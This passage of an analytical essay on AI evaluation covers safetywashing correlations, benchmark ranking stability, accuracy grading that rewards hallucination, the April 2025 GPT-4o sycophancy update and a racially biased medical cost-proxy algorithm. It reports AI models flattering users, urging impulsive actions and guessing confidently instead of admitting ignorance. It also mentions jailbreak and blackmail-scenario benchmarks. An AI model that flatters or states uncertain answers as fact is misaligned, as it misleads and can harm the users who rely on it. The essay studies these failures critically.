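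capability score*ᵢ* = (*B* · PC₁)*ᵢ*

The squares of the weights add up to 1. If there were only two benchmarks, and they were positively correlated, each weight would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would have a capability score of 1.41, while a model one above on the first and one below on the second would score 0. With the 12 real benchmarks, the capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models, so models that were good at one task were usually good at the others.

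Finally, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark. This compares how the two sets of scores rank the models. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer result.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
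|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that a language-model judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
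| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly and positively with capability. The combined capability score captured 71% of the variation in the capability benchmarks, so their own correlations with it must typically have been about 84%. MT-Bench, at 78.7%, was therefore almost as closely tied to capability as a typical capability benchmark, while Chatbot Arena was less closely tied.

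The count of half depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. GPQA is a science test, but the researchers included it because its creators also proposed it for research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers also included MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena because people have used them to measure alignment with human preferences. Someone who regarded all three as capability tests would find safetywashing less common.

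Negative correlations between capability and safety scores have different explanations. More capable models were more sycophantic, which is a finding about their behaviour. The negative correlation for weaponisation risk is closer to a consequence of the scoring. WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone build weapons, and each correct answer lowers a model's safety score. More knowledgeable models will therefore do worse unless somebody removes that knowledge or trains them to withhold it. The correlations for the three subjects ranged from −81.1% to −87.5%.

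A small change in scoring can also determine whether a benchmark correlates with capability. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, where lower is better. The score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

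The bias benchmark BBQ shows how a test can be mislabeled as a measure of safety. Scores have a correlation of −37.3% with capability on questions that contain too little information to answer, but 76.8% on questions that contain the answer. BBQ's creators included the second kind as a comparison, but *Safetywashing* notes that developers including Google DeepMind have reported scores on these questions as a safety measure. This helps to explain why Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning ability than to results on other bias tests.

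Such examples show that people sometimes report capability as safety. But *Safetywashing* doesn't count the papers, grants or product announcements that have done so, or estimate how much work would otherwise have gone elsewhere. It is good evidence that many safety benchmarks could have misdirected research, but weaker evidence of how much they did.

### From correlation to safetywashing

A high correlation across models does not show that two properties are the same. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, companies with larger budgets may train more capable models and spend more on making them safe. Safety and capability scores would then rise together even if only the safety training improved safety. A better test is to change one property and measure the other, as in the experiments that removed models' tendency to refuse.

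Greater capability may also actually improve some safety properties. A model that knows more about medicine is less likely to recommend a fatal dose by mistake. *Safetywashing* accepts that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents, and that safety properties closely tied to capability will probably improve as models do. It concludes that safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves.

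When a score rises, a company might claim that its model is safer in some respect, and also that its safety research made it safer. If a larger model avoids more misconceptions on TruthfulQA, the first claim may be true even if the second is false. Safetywashing in the strict sense concerns the second claim. The first claim, even if true, covers only one kind of safety, since the larger model may also know more about weapons.

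A low correlation, for its part, does not make a benchmark valid. Scores drawn at random would have no correlation with capability and would measure nothing. Ordinary measurement error has a milder version of the same effect:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in safety scores that is not random error, and the formula assumes that the capability scores contain no error. If the true correlation is 80% but reliability is only 0.25, the observed correlation will be about 40%, the level below which *Safetywashing* calls a correlation low. *Safetywashing* acknowledges that a low correlation is little evidence of a benchmark's quality. It also recommends designing safety benchmarks that do not correlate with capability, but a designer could follow that advice by making a less reliable test. The recommendation makes sense only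 alongside other evidence of validity.

With 26 models, an observed correlation of 62% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The models also varied widely in size, from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the larger open models of early 2024. The correlations could be much weaker among models of similar size, which are often the ones a buyer must choose between.

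### Newer models and less stable correlations

Results for newer models are less uniform. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which showed that R-Judge favors models that always answer "unsafe", tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It measured capability by combining MMLU and GPQA scores. In July 2026 the researchers expanded two comparisons to about 40 models.

| Outcome | Correlation with capability, original models | Correlation after expansion |
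|---|---|---|
| Success at retail tasks | +0.60 | Not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 |

Capability predicted success at tasks but had no consistent relationship with safety. The margins of error are too wide to show whether either safety correlation changed after the expansion. This analysis is a partial follow-up to *Safetywashing*, not a replication, because it used different safety tests and a narrower measure of capability. It didn't repeat the tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge that had correlations above 80% in 2024, so those results may still hold.

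The new results suggest that capability leaves much of the variation in safety scores unexplained. Models with similar capability scores but different developers often differed in safety. After the researchers adjusted for capability, differences between developers were associated with about 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% of the remaining variation in resisting jailbreaks. Chance would produce part of this association because each developer contributed only a few models. After the same adjustment, scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks. If both tests measured only general capability, little correlation should have remained.

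As with calibration, the choice of metric mattered. R-Judge's headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised as safe, another score from the same test, had a correlation of only 0.16. The number of models mattered too, as that second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested just nine. In another comparison, two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. When groups of seven were drawn at random from those 18 models, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

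A correlation between safety and capability therefore depends on the models, tests and scoring rules used. *Safetywashing* provides strong evidence about several popular benchmarks in 2024, but the same percentages may not apply to the models of 2026.

### Hardt's defence of flawed benchmarks

Even if effort follows flawed scores, the result may be better than any available alternative. Hardt accepts nearly every complaint about benchmarks, including that researchers overfit to them and that results often fail to carry over to the real world. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", but defends them because researchers mainly need them to rank methods. If the method that does best on a flawed test also does best elsewhere, researchers can optimise for the score for years and still end up with better methods.

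The best evidence on whether benchmarks misdirect research comes from ImageNet. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set, but their ranking changed little. In one version of the new test, none of the top 13 models moved by more than one place.

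That experiment used similar pictures and the same categories. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping its size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 pictures each. They removed any category that overlapped with ImageNet's and took pictures from a huge web collection. A program labelled the pictures by matching their captions to definitions of the categories, which produced many wrong labels.

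The researchers then trained nine influential designs for image-recognition models, from AlexNet in 2012 to more recent ones, from scratch on ImageNot, with the same tuning budget for each. The designs ranked in the same order by accuracy as on ImageNet. Accuracy was much lower, ranging from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

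This result bears directly on the fourth premise because the experiment comes close to rerunning history with a different benchmark. If the field had used ImageNot in the 2010s, researchers could have recognised the same improvements in the same order. ImageNet's many dogs and American pictures do not seem to have led researchers to the wrong designs.

Research without shared tests also has a poor record. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966, two leading AI researchers gave students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. After years of such unmet promises, DARPA turned to shared tests in the 1980s because it needed to know whether the research it funded was making progress. The audits and error analyses that Raji and colleagues propose may work better for broad abilities, and Thomas and Uminsky propose combining several metrics with accounts from the people affected.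 But neither paper compares a field that used these methods with one that pursued leaderboard scores.

However, all nine designs in the ImageNot experiment had already succeeded on ImageNet. Researchers would probably have abandoned a design that did poorly on ImageNet, even if it would have done well on ImageNot, so the comparison could not include it. The experiment shows that ImageNet was a good guide to the designs researchers kept. It can't show whether they missed better ones or should have worked on something other than labelling pictures.

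A benchmark can also stop being a good guide as scores rise. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' accuracy on ImageNet's original labels with their accuracy on an improved set. The two rose closely together among the weaker half of the models, but the relationship weakened among the stronger ones. Several models' predictions matched the improved labels better than the original labels did. By then, part of a higher ImageNet score came from reproducing mistakes in the original labels.

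Hardt himself doubts that stable rankings extend to large language models. Models may have been trained on very different amounts of material resembling the test, so a worse model can win because it was better prepared. He recommends training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. In rankings that combine many tasks, adding weak models can also change which strong model comes first.

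Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by the sum of their positions on three tasks, where lower is better. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with a total of 4 to B's 5. Models C and D are then added. They do worse than both A and B on the first two tasks, but on the third they beat A and lose to B. A falls to fourth place on that task, which raises its total to 6. B's total is still 5, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

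For image recognition in the 2010s, the evidence is mostly against the fourth premise. The evidence for language models is much less clear, and ImageNot offers no direct evidence about safety research. Safetywashing could also do harm even when rankings are stable. If a benchmark mainly follows capability, it may rank models consistently on every dataset and still lead safety researchers to work on problems that larger models would have solved anyway.

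### Rankings and absolute levels

Some safety decisions need only a ranking. For example, a researcher comparing three ways of training a model to refuse harmful requests wants to know which works best. Deciding whether to release a model usually requires an absolute measure of its safety, because even the safest model available may be too dangerous.

Suppose a company will release a model only if it gives dangerous help in fewer than 1% of attempts. On the company's benchmark, three models do so in 0.5%, 2% and 4% of attempts, so only the first passes. On a new set of attacks, the figures are 5%, 12% and 20%. The ranking is unchanged, but none of the models now meets the 1% limit. The experiments that support Hardt's defence found a similar pattern, in which the order of models stayed stable while their accuracy changed a lot. They are therefore also evidence against treating a benchmark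 score as an absolute measure of performance. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against taking their finding to show that benchmarks validly measure what a model can do.

The level of performance a decision requires also depends on the consequences of an error. Raji and colleagues cite the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want at least 99%. That person could not learn from a ranking of mushroom classifiers whether the best one was accurate enough.

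The top-ranked model can be the wrong one for a particular use. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss GraphCast, an AI weather model that beat a leading conventional forecasting system on several standard measures. Those measures penalise errors about storms too lightly, and GraphCast's longer-range forecasts tend to be blurry. An energy company preparing for extreme winds needs evidence that a better score leads to better decisions, which the leaderboard does not provide.

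Safety rankings are also less stable than image-recognition rankings, as Khan and Hadfield-Menell found when they swapped prompts and scorers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that Llama 3.1 8B ranked first of 18 models on AgentHarm but last on R-Judge at recognising safe records as safe. The two tests measure different behaviour, so both results could be right. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which can make a less capable model look better behaved.

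A ranking can still help with an absolute decision, such as whether to release a new model, if it includes a model that has caused few incidents in use. This works only if the tests have predicted incidents before and the new model will do the same job with similar abilities.

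## Three cases in which optimising the wrong measure did harm

ImageNet led researchers to better methods despite its flaws, but other flawed measures have done harm. Grading answers only as right or wrong rewards language models for guessing when they are uncertain. Optimising for user approval helped make ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025. A medical algorithm that American hospitals relied on used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need, so it passed over Black patients who were sicker than white patients with the same score. The harm is easiest to attribute to the measure in the medical case, because researchers changed only the measure and the outcome changed.

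### Grading that rewards guessing

A question-answering system should give correct information and admit when it doesn't know. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this measure helps explain why models keep producing plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

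If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, giving that answer earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1, the average score for answering is

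*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A tester who wants answers only from models that are more than 50% confident should therefore set a penalty of 1. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3, and 90% needs a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

Suppose a model can answer 60 of a test's 100 questions correctly without guessing, and its guesses on the other 40 are right 10% of the time.

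| Strategy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guess | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |

Guessing adds 4 correct answers and 36 false ones, and accuracy counts only the 4.

Real models show the same pattern. *Why language models hallucinate* compares two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model was slightly more accurate, at 24% against 22%, but it answered 75% of the questions wrongly, against 26% for the newer model, which declined to answer about half. If one point were subtracted for each wrong answer, the scores would be −51 and −4, and a model that never answered would beat both with a score of 0. A penalty discourages guessing, but the score still needs to be read alongside the number of right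 answers.

SimpleQA's designers had anticipated the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a scorer that counts unattempted questions separately from wrong answers, and says an ideal model would give as few wrong answers as possible. People often report only the accuracy anyway. Most other tests don't record unattempted questions separately. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade chats on a scale of 1 to 10, and its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

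### A fix that lowers accuracy

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of their work, tested whether scoring models on accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting a remedy for hallucinations. The researchers gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to four leading models of late 2025, then added a consistency check in which each model answered twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they agreed, the model gave the first answer. Otherwise it abstained.

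The next table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1, so rounding may have shifted them by a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Right with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
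| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some right answers, which lowered every model's accuracy by between 3 and 13 points. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check, while one who counted a wrong answer as −1 would adopt it for all four models.

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question itself. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When they told the models that abstaining would earn half a point, equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the check improved all four scores. The check also seemed to help when abstaining earned nothing, but in that case the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.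 That result therefore shows the value of a second attempt, not that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

The models also remained overconfident after learning the rules. With rubrics equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering. A model that guessed only because it expected lenient grading should have stopped. These results could mean that training made the habit of guessing hard to drop, or that the models are poor judges of what they know.

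### Guessing rates in late 2026

Some evaluators have begun to penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025 because scoring without a penalty for errors encourages companies to train models that attempt every question. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) draws its 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer to a difficult question than a right one.

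The firm reports a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%.

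The hallucination rate excludes right answers, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are false. It also doesn't distinguish blind guesses from wrong answers that the model had good reason to be confident in. A model that was 90% confident of every answer, and right 90% of the time, would have a hallucination rate of 100% because it would never abstain.

The firm therefore also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score is 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Together with its hallucination rate, this implies that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable is the better choice for someone who can easily check an answer and loses little from a false one. Carbon is better if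 a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

One of the best-known overall rankings now also penalises hallucination. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. If the second part is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the model that can answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing would get 11 index points from AA-Omniscience by declining to answer the rest, and 6.4 by guessing.

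Developers can lower the hallucination rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Google's return to the top three companies on the index that month partly to lower hallucination. Artificial Analysis then replaced many of the easier questions, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% in November is not evidence that OpenAI's models had become more prone to hallucination.

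### How much of the guessing comes from grading

Hallucination begins before anyone grades a model's answers. Kalai and colleagues show that learning to predict text is enough to produce falsehoods, even if the text contains none. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that a model could learn, so it has to memorise each one. In a simplified setting, the share of false answers is at least about as large as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues use grading to explain why later training, which ought to remove these errors, leaves so many. OpenAI accepts in its summary of the work that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

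*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists evaluation as one of four sources of hallucination, along with limits on what any computer program can work out, gaps and errors in the training data, and a trade-off between creativity and factual accuracy. Its proofs that hallucination is inevitable either require the model to answer or treat "I don't know" as a failure. A model that may abstain can avoid a falsehood on any question, though abstaining makes it less useful. Gaps in the data are a better objection to blaming evaluation alone, since they determine how many questions a model has to guess at or decline.

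Differences between companies make it harder to blame hallucination on grading alone. Developers face much the same public benchmarks, yet hallucination rates among leading models in late 2026 ranged from 4% to 59%. Grading may give every developer a reason to encourage guessing, but some have evidently resisted more than others. Three of the four researchers behind the theory worked at OpenAI when they first published it, and a company that trains models decides which scores to pursue.

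Direct observations of models guessing are consistent with the theory but don't test it. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out its subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined on 34% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest, getting 52% of those answers wrong. Across both versions, 75% of wrong answers showed no sign of doubt. The researchers made no claim about why the models guessed, and their instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged the models from asking for clarification.

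The evidence supports only the limited criticism that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing and penalises some remedies. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both kinds of grading, so their work does not show how many false answers better grading would have prevented. They also counted false answers rather than measuring the harm to people who believed them.

### User approval and the GPT-4o update

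On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. The company wanted the model to be useful and supportive without being sycophantic (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). One of its measures of success was user approval, which people can express by giving a ChatGPT response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

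OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company optimised this measure. OpenAI trains the model by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' votes and changed how the model handled memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

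A made-up example shows how this can happen. Imagine that the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' votes give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the votes have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the remaining weight, training favours flattery when

0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 1.0(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*

which means when *w* is above about 0.44. At a weight of 0.3 the candid answer still wins, and the votes can be a useful addition. At 0.5 the flattering answer wins, although both signals rate the answers exactly as before. A change that looked harmless when OpenAI tested it alone could therefore tip the balance in combination with others.

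The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional reliance on the chatbot. It did not estimate how many people were harmed.

Before the release, the company had put the model through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it examined | Result for the update |
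|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model behaved in conversation | Some disliked its tone or found it slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, with some questions on suicide and health | No warning mentioned |
| A/B test with a small group of users | Votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

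An A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one and compares the results, is normally a good way to find out how a product performs outside the laboratory. Here it had the same flaw as the training signal. OpenAI had just trained the model partly to win users' votes, so their votes for it were poor evidence that it had improved in any other way. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

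OpenAI's release process had no test of sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become a condition for release. Public tests of sycophancy also existed, including one that *Safetywashing* used in 2024.

OpenAI discovered the problem by watching how people used the new version and reading their complaints. By Sunday 27 April the fault was clear. That night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first.

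User approval was probably an important cause, but neither of OpenAI's accounts isolates its effect by comparing the update with a version trained without the votes. The company said only that the votes had "likely" amplified the shift, and it called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also had a reason to present the fault as a technical one, and no outside researcher could inspect the training.

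The decision to release was a separate failure, in which OpenAI put favourable numbers ahead of the unease of a few testers. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, considers this the biggest mistake, and OpenAI also concluded that it had made the wrong call. But "slightly off" is a vague objection, and a company that held back every update on such grounds would release very few. A test of sycophancy would have let the company measure what made the testers uneasy.

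Later research supports the idea that people can approve of answers that don't benefit them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. After talking to a sycophantic model, people were less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced that they were right. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more, so a company that relied on those ratings would have chosen the model with the worse effect.

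Litigation has so far produced more allegations about GPT-4o than evidence about this update. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleged that the model's design, including its sycophancy, contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. The boy died two weeks before the April update, so the withdrawn version could not have caused his death. The case bears on whether GPT-4o was already too agreeable before the update, which comparing the update with the previous version could not have revealed.

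### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

The best evidence that a measure caused harm comes from an older kind of system. American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so many hospitals used commercial algorithms to find the patients with the greatest need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

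The algorithm's developers had no direct record of need, so they trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. This seemed reasonable because sick people generally cost more to treat. The algorithm used insurance claims data, including diagnoses, medicines and past spending, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost were automatically considered for the programme, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

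The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores and the medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, about 26% more than the average of 3.8 among white patients.

To estimate the effect on places in the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill near the cut-off. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those qualifying automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

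The disparity arose because the health system spent less on Black patients. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year. Poverty, distance and inflexible jobs can keep people from seeing a doctor, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. The medical records in Thomas and Uminsky's stroke example had a similar fault.

The usual checks could not reveal this, because the algorithm predicted cost well. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients' care went on to cost about $35,500 on average and white patients' about $34,100. Someone who checked for racial bias by comparing predicted and actual costs would have found almost none. In symbols, where *R* is the score, the study found that

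E[cost | *R*, Black] ≈ E[cost | *R*, white]

but

E[illness | *R*, Black] > E[illness | *R*, white]

Both statements can be true because illness and cost are related differently in the two groups. If two patients are equally sick but one gets less care, a perfect prediction of spending will rank that patient lower. More data or a better algorithm would only have reproduced the disparity more exactly. The tool failed on its intended patients while predicting its target correctly, unlike medical tools that fail when hospitals use them on new kinds of patient.

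The researchers then changed the target and kept the rest of the method the same. They trained three new versions of the algorithm on the hospital's data and looked at who ranked in the top 3%.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

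Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. This experiment is much stronger evidence that the measure was at fault than anything in the other two cases. The algorithm did not create the unequal treatment reflected in the cost data, but the choice of cost as the target turned unequal spending into unequal access to extra help.

The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which found the same pattern beyond the original hospital, in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

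Counting chronic conditions can understate need, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The true disparity could therefore have been larger than the study found. The study also measured who qualified for help, not how many people became sicker or died for lack of it. Doctors had some say over who joined the programme, though the score determined which patients came to their attention.

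### Which faults a validity check would have caught

A validity check would almost certainly have caught the medical algorithm's fault before release. The algorithm used cost as a proxy for need, so the obvious check was whether patients with the same score were equally sick, both overall and within each racial group. Hospital records already contained the necessary diagnoses, and the comparison required no new methods. The cost score could still have been kept as valid evidence of future spending, which an insurer might reasonably want to know, but it was not valid evidence that one patient needed more help than another.

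A check would probably have worked for GPT-4o, depending on what it tested. A model could pass the sycophancy benchmark in *Safetywashing* by not repeating users' preferred answers, and still encourage an angry user to send a reckless message. OpenAI would have needed to test conversations about feelings and personal decisions, and to score them by something other than the user's approval. Its expert testers had noticed a change from much less evidence, which suggests the fault was not subtle.

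OpenAI would also have had to act on the result of a sycophancy test. Before April 2025 it used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and it seldom blocked a release because of them. If it had treated a sycophancy test the same way, it might have overridden a bad score because the A/B test was favourable, just as it overrode the testers' warnings.

Detecting guessing required no new test, because SimpleQA already recorded wrong answers separately before OpenAI released o4-mini. Anyone who looked at both the accuracy and error rates could see that the model seldom declined to answer. The problem persisted because most benchmarks reported accuracy and most people compared models on it. They would still have done so if another hallucination test had been added, which is why Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that developers already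 compete on.

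## How a good score can hide a risk in deployment

Users' votes helped both to train the flattering version of GPT-4o and to persuade OpenAI to release it. The false assurance argument concerns only the release, because it is about what people do once they have seen a good result:

1. Developers, buyers and regulators read a good score as evidence that a model is safe.
2. The test misses some of the failures that deployment will produce.
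3. The good score makes people less likely to look further or to add safeguards.
4. They therefore release or adopt a model with a problem that they would otherwise have found or guarded against.

Few people would dispute that readers treat scores as evidence of safety, and no test can include everything that users will do. The argument depends most on the claim that good scores reduce scrutiny. If a good score didn't change what people did, a fault the test missed would have reached users anyway, and the test would be useless but harmless. This is also the least studied of the four claims. Benchmark research mostly compares scores with other scores or with later results, and much less of it examines how readers react to scores.

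### What a test with no failures can rule out

Suppose that a model receives 400 harmful requests, the number in HarmBench, and handles every one safely. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)^400

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%, so a clean result rules out higher rates at 95% confidence. For any large number of trials *n*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. A rate of 0.75% would mean 75,000 failures in 10 million such requests. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT weekly. If each had sent one message a week, and 1% of those messages had been requests of this kind, ChatGPT would have received 10 million of them in two weeks.

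The limit is not an estimate, and 400 trials are too few to distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails rarely.

| True failure rate | Chance that 400 trials show any failure | Expected failures in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 100 |

A test of this size is good for finding common faults but nearly useless for finding rare ones. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. The need for that much evidence depends on how severe the failure is. 100 usable weapon designs in 10 million replies would be a disaster, even though the same number of rude replies would be tolerable.

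Even the limit of 0.75% is often too low. If the 400 items are 40 requests, each reworded ten times, and the model responds the same way to all ten versions, the test amounts to 40 trials and the limit rises to 7.2%. If the scorer detects only half of the failures, the original limit doubles to 1.5%. And if the developer kept adjusting the model until it passed these 400 requests, the result gives no upper limit on its failure rate for new requests.

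The calculation also assumes that the test resembles use. Suppose that a share *w* of all uses are of the kinds tested. Then

overall failure rate = *w* × (rate on tested kinds) + (1 − *w*) × (rate on untested kinds)

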